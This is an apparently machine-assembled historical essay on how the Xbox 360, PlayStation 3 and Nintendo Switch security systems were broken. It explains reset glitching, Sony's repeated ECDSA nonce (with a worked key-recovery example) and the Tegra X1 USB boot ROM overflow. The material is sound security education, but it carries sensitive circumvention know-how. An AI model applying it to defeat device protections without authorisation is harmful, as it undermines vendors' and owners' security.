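If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.25 of succeeding, the glitch works within ten attempts about 94% of the time and within twenty 99.7% of the time, and it takes four attempts on average. On the older consoles, most owners waited less than 30 seconds for the console to start, although it could take a few minutes.

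Microsoft had limited failed starts, so an unmodified console restarts five times and then stops with flashing red lights. The glitch would still work within five attempts 76% of the time, and an owner could press the power button to try again. But attackers could remove the limit because it was in the management controller's software. According to Positive Labs, Microsoft had encrypted this software with a method that hackers already knew, and had neither signed it nor protected it against rewriting. GliGli's version of the software restarted the console until the glitch worked.

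The 25% success rate is an average, and GliGli noticed that some altered bootloaders glitched more easily than others. But even at a 5% success rate, about 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A designer can make success rarer and can also penalize failure, for example by having the console permanently disable itself after a number of failed starts. A games company would hesitate to do that, since it would also destroy the consoles of customers with a loose connection or a failing flash chip.

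### Revisions and answers

Microsoft updated the older consoles with a split bootloader like the Slim's. This stopped the first version of the attack, so owners had to use the less precise method developed for the Slim. Positive Labs reports that this remained the only method for almost six years, apart from some expensive commercial modchips, and that owners often waited several minutes for a successful start.

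One of those commercial products glitched the fuse check instead. If the console misread its fuses, it would start a bootloader that Microsoft had revoked, and the 2009 technique would work again.

Later improvements came from testing common assumptions. The Positive Labs researcher could find no published reason why modchips had stopped using the test signal that slowed older consoles so effectively, so he tried it, and it still worked. His only problem was that the processor took far too long to reach the check when slowed from the start, so he delayed the signal until just before the comparison.

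Detailed circuit diagrams of the Slim, posted online after 2021, showed that it had the test signal too. The signal slowed the Slim by a factor of 640 and let owners start their consoles almost at once. The researcher then removed the need for a modchip by reprogramming the console's management controller, which already had access to the reset line, to send the pulse. He only needed to add a couple of wires and a resistor or two.

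Microsoft also changed the hardware. Some late circuit boards lacked the contacts that modchips used to track start-up, so hackers made spring-loaded adapters to reach a connection at the edge of the chip. Reset glitching was not possible on Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

### Software alone, after nineteen years

Until 2025, every public method of running unsigned code required the owner to open the console. That February, Grimdoomer released Bad Update, which needs only software. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes how he did it.

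He had examined the hypervisor about fifteen years earlier and found nothing useful. Since then he had worked for seven years as a professional security engineer. He searched again, using a console he had already hacked and could watch from the inside, and again found no simple bug. So he looked at the memory that the processor encrypts but does not check.

When the processor encrypts a page of this memory, it mixes in a ten-bit number that changes each time the console reuses the page. The same data at the same address can therefore have only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 encrypted forms until the console restarts. Microsoft had given game developers a function for encrypting their own data, and Grimdoomer could use it to get a valid encrypted form of any data he chose. He then had the console reuse the page until the same number came up, and replaced the original data with his own.

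Grimdoomer needed something valuable that relied on unchecked memory, and he found it in a small program that Microsoft had written and signed to update bootloaders. The hypervisor runs this program with full privileges, and the program keeps some of its working data in the unchecked region while it decompresses the update. By changing that data at the right instant, Grimdoomer could make the program overwrite part of the hypervisor.

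The work took about two and a half months. Grimdoomer's first version started from a modified saved game in *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland*, succeeded about 35% of the time, and could take up to half an hour. Owners had to repeat it every time they turned the console off. Retrying was less attractive when each attempt took twenty minutes, and Grimdoomer advised people to keep using the reset glitch.

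Others soon made it more convenient. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025) reported that by March 2025 a USB stick and the free trial of another game were enough, even on the late Winchester models, which were better protected than earlier ones. In August, Dubey's *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2* (2025) reported a success rate of 80% and two runs that each took less than 45 seconds. Grimdoomer had told Microsoft about the flaw, but Free60's *Bad Update Hack* notes that the system software of November 2019 was still the latest version on 1 October 2025, so Microsoft had not fixed it more than seven months after the release.

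The hypervisor resisted public software attacks for 18 years after the patch of January 2007, but this record is weaker evidence of its strength than it looks. Grimdoomer, who was experienced, then defeated it in a few months of work. The weakness in the encrypted memory was part of the original design, and his exploit, Bad Update, works in principle on every version of the system software, though he would have to adapt it to each one. An attacker with his skills might therefore have succeeded much sooner.

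### Lifetime by milestone

| Milestone | Public break | Time from release |
|---|---|---|
| Copied games (no unsigned code) | Altered drive firmware, May 2006 | About 6 months |
| First public unsigned code on a retail unit | Demonstration of the hypervisor bug, 30 December 2006 | 13 months |
| First unrepairable break | Reset glitch, August 2011 | About 5 years 9 months |
| Cheap or widespread use | Reset-glitch modchips, from August 2011 | About 5 years 9 months |
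| Same, without opening the console | Bad Update, February 2025 | About 19 years 3 months |

Steil's figure of twelve months for the Xbox 360 is close to the figure in the second row of the table, and even closer to the date when the people who found the hypervisor bug first got it working in private.

The timing attack does not count as unrepairable, because Microsoft could replace the faulty bootloader and eventually did. The date for cheap use is more debatable. Owners who had never installed the August 2009 update could use that year's technique without a modchip, and counting from then would shorten the figure by almost two years. But Microsoft sold new consoles with the latest software and required it for online play, so the number of consoles open to that technique could only shrink. The reset glitch worked on current consoles, including the newest model, and needed little more than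 an inexpensive programmable chip and some soldering.

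## The PlayStation 3: a signing key computed from its own signatures

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in Japan on 11 November 2006 and in America six days later, according to Copetti's *PlayStation 3*. For more than three years nobody published a way past its main protections. Hackers got through most of them during 2010, and in the last days of that year the group fail0verflow announced that it had calculated Sony's secret signing keys from the signatures on the console's software.

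### What Sony built

The console's Cell processor combined one general-purpose core with several smaller ones. Slides by Bushing and colleagues show three layers of software running on the general-purpose core: a hypervisor at the bottom, a kernel called GameOS above it, and games on top. Games therefore had less control over the machine than they did on either Xbox.

Sony could also isolate one of the smaller cores. Isolating it closed almost all of its 256 KB of private memory to the rest of the chip, including the hypervisor. Small programs called loaders ran there, decrypting each piece of software and checking its signature. Even an attacker who controlled the rest of the console was not supposed to be able to read a key.

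The boot ROM started a loader called bootldr, which checked the next program in the chain, lv0. Another loader, metldr, started the separate loaders for the hypervisor, the kernel and the games. Bootldr and metldr were the two early loaders that Sony could not replace with an update.

Sony also gave hobbyists much of what they usually hack consoles to get. A menu option called "Install Other OS" (OtherOS) let owners install Linux, and Steil wrote in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that Sony even sponsored its adaptation to the console. Linux ran above the hypervisor, which blocked its access to Sony's keys and some of the hardware, notably 3D graphics.

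Sony left OtherOS out of the redesigned Slim model it launched in September 2009. Owners of older consoles kept the option for the time being.

### A glitch from inside Linux

George Hotz, an American known for unlocking the iPhone, began work on the console after the Slim appeared. Martin reported in *PS3 hacked, public release soon?* (2010) that the hack took him five weeks. According to The Register (2010), he spent the first three looking for a way into the console's memory and concluded that software alone would not be enough.

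Hotz's attack started from Linux on an older console. The hypervisor kept a page table, a list of the parts of memory that Linux could use, and deleted an entry whenever Linux gave up a block. Hotz glitched the memory connection so that a deletion failed, and Linux kept access to a block that the hypervisor had marked as free. Once the hypervisor put a new page table in that block, Hotz could write his own entries in the table and gain access to all of the memory.

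Hotz had published the code by 26 January 2010, the date of Engadget's *PlayStation 3 exploit released, hackers rejoice*. It let him read and alter the hypervisor, but he did not get into the isolated core or obtain any keys from it. Steil did not count this as a working hack of the security system. Hotz hoped the release would "ignite the PS3 scene", according to a statement that a reader copied into the comments on OSnews' *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open*.

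Sony reacted two months later. It announced in the PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (28 March 2010) that an update on 1 April would disable OtherOS on the older consoles too, "due to security concerns". Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online network and to any new game or Blu-ray film that required the latest software. Those who installed it lost any data stored under Linux that they had not backed up.

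### A dongle that ran copied games

In August 2010 an Australian company, OzMods, announced PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that imitated a hub with several devices attached. The dongle gave inconsistent lengths for the devices' descriptions, so GameOS miscalculated where one description ended and overwrote a stored address. The new address directed the processor to run code supplied by the dongle.

This attack took over the kernel but neither the hypervisor nor the isolated core. It would have achieved much less on the Xbox 360, because Microsoft's hypervisor was stricter than Sony's. Sony's made memory executable whenever GameOS requested it, and did not check whether anyone had altered GameOS or a game. People could therefore change GameOS to run copied games from the hard disk.

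Sony closed the USB hole within weeks, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* recounts, but hackers got around the fix by reinstalling the old, vulnerable software. The console had a service mode for technicians, which a special USB device unlocked by proving that it held a secret key. Hackers extracted that key and used a leaked Sony service program to perform the downgrade, which the console had no fuses to block.

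Hobbyists also used the USB vulnerability to bring Linux back, even on the Slim. They loaded it in place of GameOS, which gave it access to more of the hardware than OtherOS had allowed.

### How fail0verflow reached the signatures

Fail0verflow gave its talk on 29 December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. Hackers already knew from the dongle how to control the kernel, and the group now wanted the keys in the isolated core.

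The group found that it could use the core without opening it. GameOS routinely sent encrypted programs to the isolated core for decryption, so anyone who controlled GameOS could have the core decrypt any of the console's software. The group could then search the readable code for mistakes.

One mistake was in how the console handled revocation lists, which name software that Sony no longer trusts. A loader copied the list into its private memory, using the length given in the list without checking it. The group used a list with a false length to overwrite the loader's code and run their own code inside the isolated core, where it read out the decryption keys.

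The group could not sign software with these keys, but it could now read the signatures, which Sony had encrypted along with the programs. It saw that Sony had made the signatures incorrectly.

### The repeated random number

Sony used ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), a standard method. To sign a program with hash *z*, the vendor picks a secret random number *k* and computes from it a number *r*, using elliptic-curve arithmetic that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. It then combines these with its signing key *d*:

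*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*  (mod *n*)

The signature is the pair *r* and *s*. "Mod *n*" means taking the remainder after division by *n*, a fixed prime number. Dividing a number by *k* then means finding another number that, when multiplied by *k*, leaves the same remainder as the first.

Anyone who can read the program knows *z*, *r*, *s* and *n*, but not *d* or *k*. One equation is not enough to find two unknowns. A second signature adds an equation but also a new unknown, because the vendor is supposed to pick a fresh *k* each time. Collecting more signatures therefore does not help an attacker.

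Sony used the same *k* repeatedly. Two signatures with the same *k* also have the same *r*, so the mistake is obvious to anyone who compares them. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the term *rd*, which leaves *k* as the only unknown:

*k* = (*z<sub>1</sub>* − *z<sub>2</sub>*) / (*s<sub>1</sub>* − *s<sub>2</sub>*)  (mod *n*)

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the signing key:

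*d* = (*s<sub>1</sub>k* − *z<sub>1</sub>*) / *r*  (mod *n*)

An example with small numbers shows how little work this takes. Let *n* = 17 and *r* = 7. (Here *r* is chosen for the example; in real ECDSA it is computed from *k*.) One program has hash *z<sub>1</sub>* = 4 and signature value *s<sub>1</sub>* = 13, and another has *z<sub>2</sub>* = 9 and *s<sub>2</sub>* = 9.

From the first program alone, an attacker cannot tell which key is right. The key *d* = 5 fits with *k* = 3, but *d* = 6 fits equally well with *k* = 14. With both programs, the attacker calculates:

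- *k* = (4 − 9) / (13 − 9) = −5 / 4. Modulo 17, −5 is the same as 12, so *k* = 12 / 4 = 3.
- *d* = (13 × 3 − 4) / 7 = 35 / 7 = 5.

The second program confirms the result. Its signature value should be (9 + 7 × 5) / 3 = 44 / 3. Since 44 and 27 leave the same remainder when divided by 17, this equals 27 / 3 = 9.

The attacker can now sign any program. For one with hash 2, *s* = (2 + 7 × 5) / 3 = 37 / 3 modulo 17. Since 37 is the same as 3 modulo 17, *s* = 3 / 3 = 1. A console would accept the pair *r* = 7 and *s* = 1 as the vendor's signature.

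Real keys have dozens of digits, but the steps are the same. In the Slashdot discussion of samzenpus's *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (2010), Marcan, one of the speakers, put the computing time at milliseconds. He added that the console's code for verifying signatures was sound. Sony had made the mistake in the program it used in-house to produce signatures, so nobody could have found it by testing the console's checks alone.

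The remedy was also simple. Fail0verflow's slides include the signing code for the group's Homebrew Channel on the Wii, which draws 30 random bytes for each signature and stops if it gets fewer. In *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (Schneier on Security, 2011), the security writer Bruce Schneier observed only that Sony had not paid enough attention to its random number generator.

### A key that Sony could not withdraw

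Fail0verflow offered no proof during the talk but followed it with a demonstration video, which Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* called "a bit underwhelming". The group published its method but not the keys. Hotz then reappeared and within days published the root key for metldr, which he had obtained with an exploit he did not disclose. yzu.moe's *PS3 cracked wide open* (2011) described both releases on 6 January.

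Sony could easily generate a new signing key, and if it used a new *k* for each signature, nobody could calculate that key from the signatures. But Sony could not update metldr, so every console already sold would still accept loaders signed with the old key. Marcan expected that a new key would not help Sony much, because owners could reinstall old software and get the isolated core to decrypt new programs.

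Sony also could not rely on its online service to identify altered consoles. As a commenter on Slashdot's *Why Sony Cannot Stop PS3 Pirates* pointed out, the service can check only what the console reports. An owner who could change almost all the software could make the console report whatever version Sony expected.

The keys to bootldr were still secret, so in new system software Sony moved everything that had depended on metldr into lv0, which bootldr decrypted and checked. Attackers could no longer read the new software, and a console that had installed it did not run programs signed with the published keys. Owners who wanted to keep an altered console stayed on version 3.55 or earlier and mostly went without newer games. GamesIndustry.biz judged in 2012 that Sony had coped relatively well until then.

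### Sony v. Hotz

Sony also sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in California on 11 January 2011, alleging among other things that they had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against circumventing copy protection. Commenters on MetaFilter's *Sony Sues PS3 Hackers* (2011) immediately asked whether a Californian court had jurisdiction, since Hotz lived in New Jersey. Sony separately warned owners that using circumvention devices or software broke its licence and network terms, in a statement that Engadget's *GeoHot* page reproduces.

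Three months later, on 11 April, Sony announced a settlement with Hotz in the PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011). Hotz accepted a permanent injunction against further work of this kind on Sony's products, and the case ended without a ruling on whether publishing the key had been illegal.

The lawsuit could not make the key secret again, but it may have delayed the next break. Marcan wrote in 2012 that his group had known of a likely way into bootldr and "never bothered" to pursue it after the lawsuit. Lawsuits deter only attackers who use their own names or live where a court can reach them.

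### The leak of 2012

Keys for lv0 appeared online in October 2012, and another group, calling itself the Three Musketeers, said it had found them earlier and had meant to keep them private. According to the statement in SiliconANGLE's *PlayStation 3 Low Level Decryption Codes Leaked, Console Hackers Descend* (2012), the group published them because it feared that others would make money from its work. It is not known how long before the leak the group found the keys.

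Marcan explained in comments on Slashdot's *PS3 Encryption Keys Leaked* (2012) that Sony had signed lv0 with the same faulty program, so its signing key had been vulnerable from the start. Only encryption protected the signing key, and the decryption key was inside bootldr. Marcan believed that bootldr contained the same bug as metldr. But bootldr ran only at start-up, when an attacker controlled nothing else, so he expected an attack to need extra hardware and hours or days of automatic restarts. The Three Musketeers may have used this method or a different one.

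The leak permanently ended the secrecy of Sony's software. Every new version had to run on old consoles, and hackers now had all the keys those consoles shared, so they could decrypt any future update or game on a PC. People who already had a modified console could keep it up to date and play new games.

Owners of unaltered consoles gained much less. Anyone with the signing key could sign a new lv0, but installing it required writing directly to the flash memory, using either special hardware or another bug in the current software. Marcan complained that other commenters confused reading Sony's updates with altering them. Nate Lawson of the security firm Root Labs took a similar view in Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony PS3 hacked again*. He expected Sony to rely on obfuscation (making its code hard to understand) and thought it still had many options left.

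Some years later, according to Emulation General Wiki's *PS3 modding*, hackers found a bug in the console's web browser that let them unlock older models without special hardware, even after Sony had updated them.

### The models that held out

Sony could correct the mistake in consoles it had not yet built. According to the wiki, it did so in about January 2011. Consoles that left the factory with version 3.55 or earlier could still run altered system software, but later ones could not. tecnodexter's *clarifying confusion on ps3 development* (2012) quotes Marcan, who presumed that Sony had given the newer machines new early loaders and signed their software properly.

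These models resisted altered system software for a long time. Time Extension's *History In The Making* (January 2026) reported a modification for the last Slim consoles and the Super Slim, a smaller model from September 2012. An inexpensive microcontroller board changes the contents of memory from outside, which no update can prevent. Hotz had also attacked the memory. The PlayStation 3 lacked the encryption and checksums that protected the hypervisor's memory on the Xbox 360, and Sony did not add them in fifteen years of fixes.

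In March 2026 Sony was still issuing updates, and PlayFront's *Immortal with 4.93* (2026) interpreted the latest one as another measure against hackers. In September researchers extracted a key from an early stage of start-up. MPAK's *PlayStation 3 держалась 20 лет, но всё же пала* ("PlayStation 3 held out for 20 years but has fallen") (2026) attributed this to a peculiarity of the Cell processor, but its headline is misleading because most of the console's protection was gone by early 2011. PlayGround.ru's *Хакеры нашли ключ загрузчика PS3* ("Hackers have found the PS3 loader key") suggested more cautiously that the key might lead to complete custom system software for the late models.

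The Super Slim thus went more than thirteen years before an unrepairable break of this kind. Low demand was probably part of the reason. Anyone who wanted a modified PlayStation 3 could buy a used older one, so few people had reason to spend months on the newer design.

### Dating the breaks

OtherOS complicates the first milestone because, from the first day, Sony let owners run programs it had not approved. The first public break that went beyond this permission was Hotz's glitch of January 2010, three years and two months after release. If the milestone requires running code in place of Sony's game software, it was reached with the dongle of August 2010, three years and nine months after release. The dongle also gave owners a cheap way to use the break, although Sony soon patched the hole.

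The first unrepairable break came with fail0verflow's talk and Hotz's key, just over four years after release.

### Did Linux protect the console?

Fail0verflow argued that the four years were misleading. Its talk used an updated version of Steil's table, which gives these figures for consoles:

| Console | Released | Protection | Time to hack | Hacked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew |
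| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew |
| PSP (Sony's handheld) | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
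| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated core | 4 years | Homebrew, piracy |

By the speakers' count, the PlayStation 3 lasted twelve months without Linux, which was no better than the Xbox 360. Steil wrote that it might have been the first console never to be hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

The table's figures are rough. The four months it gives for the first Xbox is closer to when Huang privately recovered the key than to when he published. The twelve months for the PlayStation 3 also depends on the end point chosen. Counting from the launch of the Slim, Hotz's hack came after less than five months, the dongle after eleven, and fail0verflow's talk after almost sixteen.

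Marcan's testimony is the best evidence for the claim. He said that before the Slim, nobody outside Sony knew much about the console's security, apart from a minor trick for getting 3D graphics under Linux. He also said he had yet to meet anyone who had been seriously trying to hack the console before Sony dropped OtherOS and later contributed anything worthwhile. He was well placed to know, but he belonged to a group that blamed Sony for provoking it.

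The order of events only partly supports the talk's account. In their conference listing, Bushing and colleagues wrote that the first hacks came "soon after" Sony removed OtherOS. That is true of the Slim, but Hotz attacked an older console that still had Linux, and Sony removed OtherOS from those consoles after his attack. He also needed OtherOS, because Linux let him run his own code directly above the hypervisor. OtherOS may have reduced the number of people who wanted to break the console but made it easier for those who tried.

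Hotz's motive is uncertain. Steil thought that the Slim's lack of an option to install Linux had prompted him, but Martin quoted Hotz as saying that the console was "supposed to be unhackable – but nothing is unhackable", which sounds more like a response to a challenge. The dongle's makers sold a product that ran copied games but did not restore Linux.

In any case, the theory does not easily account for pirates, who had no use for permission to run Linux. They had hacked the Xbox 360's disc drive within six months, but had no public success with the PlayStation 3 for almost four years. A commenter in the Slashdot discussion suggested instead that Sony's outer defences were good but had little behind them. The console did not rely on its disc drive to decide whether a disc was genuine, and it stopped games from executing data, which blocked the saved-game attacks that had worked on other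 machines. This explanation fits what happened after August 2010, when the first hole in GameOS led to the rest within months. GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* also credited Sony with an excellent record, while taking the Linux explanation seriously.

Other consoles may also have drawn hackers away from the PlayStation 3. Steil attributed the relatively long time the GameCube went unhacked to the greater appeal of the Xbox, which came out at the same time. The people who formed fail0verflow had worked together on the Wii in 2008, and Nintendo's updates kept them busy afterwards. They might have left the PlayStation 3 alone for that reason even if it had never run Linux.

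The dates don't establish which of these explanations is right, and all of them may be partly right. But four years is a poor measure of how much work it took to break the protection, because Hotz got past the hypervisor in five weeks and fail0verflow presented the signing keys about four months after the dongle appeared.

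## The Nintendo Switch: a flaw in the Tegra X1's permanent boot code

Nintendo released the Switch on 3 March 2017. It used an existing Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, instead of commissioning its own processor as Microsoft had for the Xbox 360. Nvidia's Shield TV media player and a Google tablet already used the chip, so a mistake in Nvidia's boot ROM would affect all these products. Nvidia also sold a development kit containing the chip, which let attackers study the boot ROM on a board that had none of Nintendo's protections.

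### Getting in through the Wi-Fi login page

Hackers had already broken into the Switch's software before anyone published a flaw in the boot ROM. Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019), in *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*, began their research when the console went on sale and thought Nintendo had learned from its mistakes. Attackers had often entered its earlier consoles through the web browser, and the Switch did not offer one. But it had a hidden browser for public Wi-Fi login pages, which hackers redirected to a page of their own. A hobbyist group called ReSwitched released a toolkit that did this, using a browser bug already known from attacks on iPhones.

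The browser had few privileges, but a mistake outside the browser gave it more. A program was supposed to register its process number before requesting a system service. If it didn't, its number stayed at zero, and the console gave unrestricted access to every process numbered below eight. Hackers could guess this rule because Nintendo's previous handheld, the 3DS, worked similarly.

In December 2017 three hackers explained at the Chaos Communication Congress how they had broken several layers of the console's software. The best date for the first public unsigned code is the date of their talk, just under ten months after the console's release. Nintendo fixed bugs of this kind with updates.

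### Why the boot ROM accepts programs over USB

A new device's storage is blank until the factory fills it, and a failed update can damage the bootloader of an older one. In both cases the boot ROM has no working bootloader to start, so Nvidia provided a USB recovery mode in which a PC can send the chip a small repair program. The chip enters this mode when it finds no valid bootloader, when someone forces it with a hardware signal at power-on, or when software requests it before a restart.

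Nvidia left this mode available in finished products but made the chip accept only commands authenticated by the device's maker. Lu (2022) noted in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* that, as a result, only Nvidia's factories could revive a dead Shield TV. Lu got around the restriction with the same flaw that hackers had used on the Switch.

### A reply that was too long

Katherine Temkin, a member of ReSwitched, described the flaw and an attack on it called Fusée Gelée in *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018). The faulty code handled routine USB messages, which the ROM answers without requiring authentication.

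A PC can ask a USB device for its status, and the correct answer is two bytes long. The request also gives the longest reply that the PC will accept. If the device has *a* bytes available and the PC requests at most *r*, the device should send

*n* = min(*a*, *r*)

For certain requests, Nvidia's code set *a* equal to *r* instead of to the true length of the answer. The field for *r* has 16 bits, so the ROM could copy up to 2<sup>16</sup> − 1 = 65,535 bytes into a much smaller buffer. It compared *a* with *r* only after the copy, and because the two were equal, an earlier comparison would not have limited the copy either.

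The sender also controlled most of the data in the oversized copy, so the copy could do more than crash the machine, which is often the only result. The ROM started copying at the two-byte answer and continued into neighbouring memory, where it had put the repair program arriving from the PC. The ROM checked that program only after all of it had arrived, so an attacker could send most of a program, pause, and then make the faulty status request. The copy overwrote the stack, the part of memory that holds the address where the processor continues after each routine. When the current routine ended, the processor jumped into the attacker's program.

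Modern operating systems, including the Switch's own, make such attacks harder by stopping the processor from executing data and by varying where code and data are placed in memory. Temkin found no such defences in the boot ROM, and thought Nvidia had probably left them out to save space and avoid complexity.

USB is a complicated standard, so the code for it was a likely place for mistakes. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues were writing an emulator, a program that imitates the chip on a PC, when they found the flaw during what they called a quick audit.

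### Code that ran before the locks

Near the end of a normal start, the boot ROM blocks access to the keys in the chip's fuses and hides its own code, then starts the bootloader. Fusée Gelée took control before these protections took effect, so the attacker's program could read the keys and load any software onto the main processor with the highest privileges.

This compromised every later check, because the attacker could now alter the program containing each check before it ran. Unlike the hackers who had obtained Sony's signing key, the attacker did not obtain Nintendo's, but did not need it because the altered programs could skip the signature checks.

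Because the attack changed nothing permanently, the owner had to send the program over USB every time the console started from off, but the attack was also hard to detect. According to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, owners could switch between Linux and Nintendo's system without Nintendo's existing software detecting it, provided they left the internal storage alone. Owners needed a computer and a USB cable, and they could force the console into recovery mode without opening it.

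### The leak of April 2018

Fail0verflow, the group that had calculated Sony's signing keys, found the flaw independently. It began a 90-day disclosure process with Google in January 2018, because many Android devices used Tegra chips, and planned to publish on 25 April. The group had hesitated to release anything that might mainly serve piracy, but it considered the bug so obvious that others would publish it anyway and feared a modchip maker might be first.

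Temkin had told Nvidia about the flaw, had Nintendo alerted, and planned to publish on 15 June. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in NVIDIA Tegra Chipsets Allows for Code Execution* reported that she had accepted no reward. Her agreement with Nvidia let her publish sooner if another group released the flaw. She had in mind Team Xecuter, which was advertising a product that appeared to use the same flaw or an equivalent one. Temkin argued that once someone was selling an attack, secrecy mainly kept the public from judging its own risk.

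An unidentified person published the bug on 23 April, two days before fail0verflow's deadline. Temkin released her full report and a working demonstration in response, as she explained in an email quoted in The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). Fail0verflow released its own version, ShofEL2, along with the software for running Linux, and insisted that it had found the bug first.

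Nvidia's *Security Notice* (24 April 2018) stressed that nobody could use the flaw remotely and that an attacker needed physical access to the USB port. This requirement did not protect Nintendo, because the attackers owned their consoles and already had that access.

The Switch's first unrepairable break came less than fourteen months after release, and was inexpensive to use from the start. Some people had probably known about the flaw privately for much longer. Fail0verflow had already shown signs of a boot ROM attack in January. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues had been working on the Tegra X1 since about August 2016, before the Switch existed, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented them from describing what they had found.

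### How attackers read the hidden ROM

None of these people could look for mistakes in the boot ROM until they had a copy of it, and the chip locks the ROM against reading before running anyone else's code. Several teams got past the lock by glitching. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of the Tegra X1's successor, describes how they disturbed the chip's supply voltage at the moment it should have set the lock, which left the ROM readable.

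Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues copied the boot ROM from a development kit, which they correctly expected to contain the same ROM as the console. Once one person has carried out the physical attack, everyone else can use a flaw found in the copied code, which may require only a cable. Keeping a boot ROM secret therefore helps a vendor only until someone extracts it from any product that contains it.

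### Corrections that only a factory could make

Nvidia had allowed for small mistakes in the ROM. At each start, the chip reads a few short corrections from its fuses and applies them to the boot code. Nvidia or Nintendo could use these to limit the length of the reply on new consoles. But before a device leaves the factory, its maker blows a fuse that blocks further access to the corrections. This is probably deliberate, since an owner who could add a correction could remove the signature check. The block also left Nintendo with no way to fix the boot ROM in consoles already sold.

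Nintendo reported sales of 17.79 million Switches by the end of March 2018 and 19.67 million by the end of June. Hackers began finding corrected consoles that summer, but shops still had older stock, so probably around 20 million consoles were exposed. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch as an example of a flaw that a vendor can fix only in newly made units.

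Other companies had more options. Cisco, which used the Tegra X1 in some of its products, issued an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code remained in the chip, but nobody could reach it through that mode, even after reinstalling older software. Cisco did not explain how the update disabled the mode, but a change that survives a downgrade suggests a fuse.

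Nintendo did not do the same to existing Switches. It is unclear whether Nintendo could have, but such an update would have been less useful on a console. Cisco's customers had every reason to install the update because they wanted protection, while a Switch owner who wanted to run unsigned code could refuse it. Toradex told buyers of its Tegra modules in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that it planned no action, because the flaw mattered only to those who used secure boot.

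Nvidia could repair flaws in the bootloader, the next step after the permanent boot code. In 2019 a researcher disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's standard bootloader that also defeated secure boot completely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit*. He believed it affected every Tegra device except the Switch, which has a different bootloader. Nvidia fixed the flaw with an update.

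### Nintendo's attempt to start again

Nintendo kept trying to secure the exposed consoles. The Tegra X1 contains a small security processor that Nvidia included mainly to protect video signals from copying. In its most privileged mode, this processor runs only code signed by Nvidia, and it holds secrets that the rest of the chip cannot read. The Switch already used it to generate a key, but anyone who controlled the boot processor could run the same firmware and read the key.

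Version 6.2.0 of the system software, released in late 2018, made this much harder. The security processor now generated another key, which the console needed to decrypt new system software. Before releasing the key, it took control of the boot processor and made it return to code that Nintendo had signed. Hackers had to run the security processor's firmware to get the key, and they could not alter that firmware because they could not sign the altered version. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues called the design an adept attempt.

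Using the security processor to take control of the boot processor failed because hackers still controlled the console's memory map, which determines what physical memory each address refers to. They redirected the security processor's reads and writes to memory they had prepared, so its commands had no effect on the real boot processor, and the firmware produced the key as usual.

Nintendo's next major update, version 7.0.0, bypassed the memory map and changed the key again. This time the weakness was that the firmware, like the first Xbox, authenticated the next program with one secret key instead of a signature, partly because the security processor had only dozens of kilobytes of memory. Anyone who learned the key could forge the authentication code.

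The firmware also copied some data without properly checking its length, which let Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues run fragments of approved code in the most privileged mode. The developers of Atmosphère, ReSwitched's replacement for parts of the Switch's software, ran Nintendo's firmware unaltered but gave it their own program with a forged authentication code. The firmware accepted the program and passed control to it with the keys in place.

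Hackers found ways around both updates within months. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult to secure a system once attackers have compromised its boot chain. Still, people who wanted to play new games on a modified console had to wait for each workaround.

### Modchips for corrected consoles

The corrected consoles no longer had the USB flaw, and in August 2019 Nintendo introduced a model with a revised chip, the Tegra X1+. Attackers returned to glitching, which some researchers had already used to make the Tegra X1 skip the signature check on a bootloader. A modchip could repeat the glitch at every start.

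In 2020, within about a year of the X1+ console's release, Team Xecuter brought out modchips that worked on the corrected models, including the handheld-only Switch Lite. Owners had to open the console and solder very small connections, so the attack was much less convenient than Fusée Gelée. By 2023 hobbyists had published free software that let a microcontroller board costing a few dollars do the same job.

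As on the Xbox 360, a modchip can retry until the glitch works. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* points out that fast restarts can make up for a low success rate. A glitch that works 1% of the time at 200 attempts per second takes half a second on average, while one that works 30% of the time at one attempt per second takes more than three seconds. A designer who cannot prevent a glitch can slow the attacker down by making each restart take longer, but honest owners then have to wait longer too.

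### Bans, lawsuits and a prison sentence

Nintendo could still act through its servers and the courts. Each Switch has its own certificate for Nintendo's online services, so the company can permanently ban an individual console. Each game cartridge also has its own certificate, so Nintendo can detect when many consoles use copies of the same cartridge. As with earlier consoles, bans do not affect a machine that stays offline, and a careful owner can hide much from the servers.

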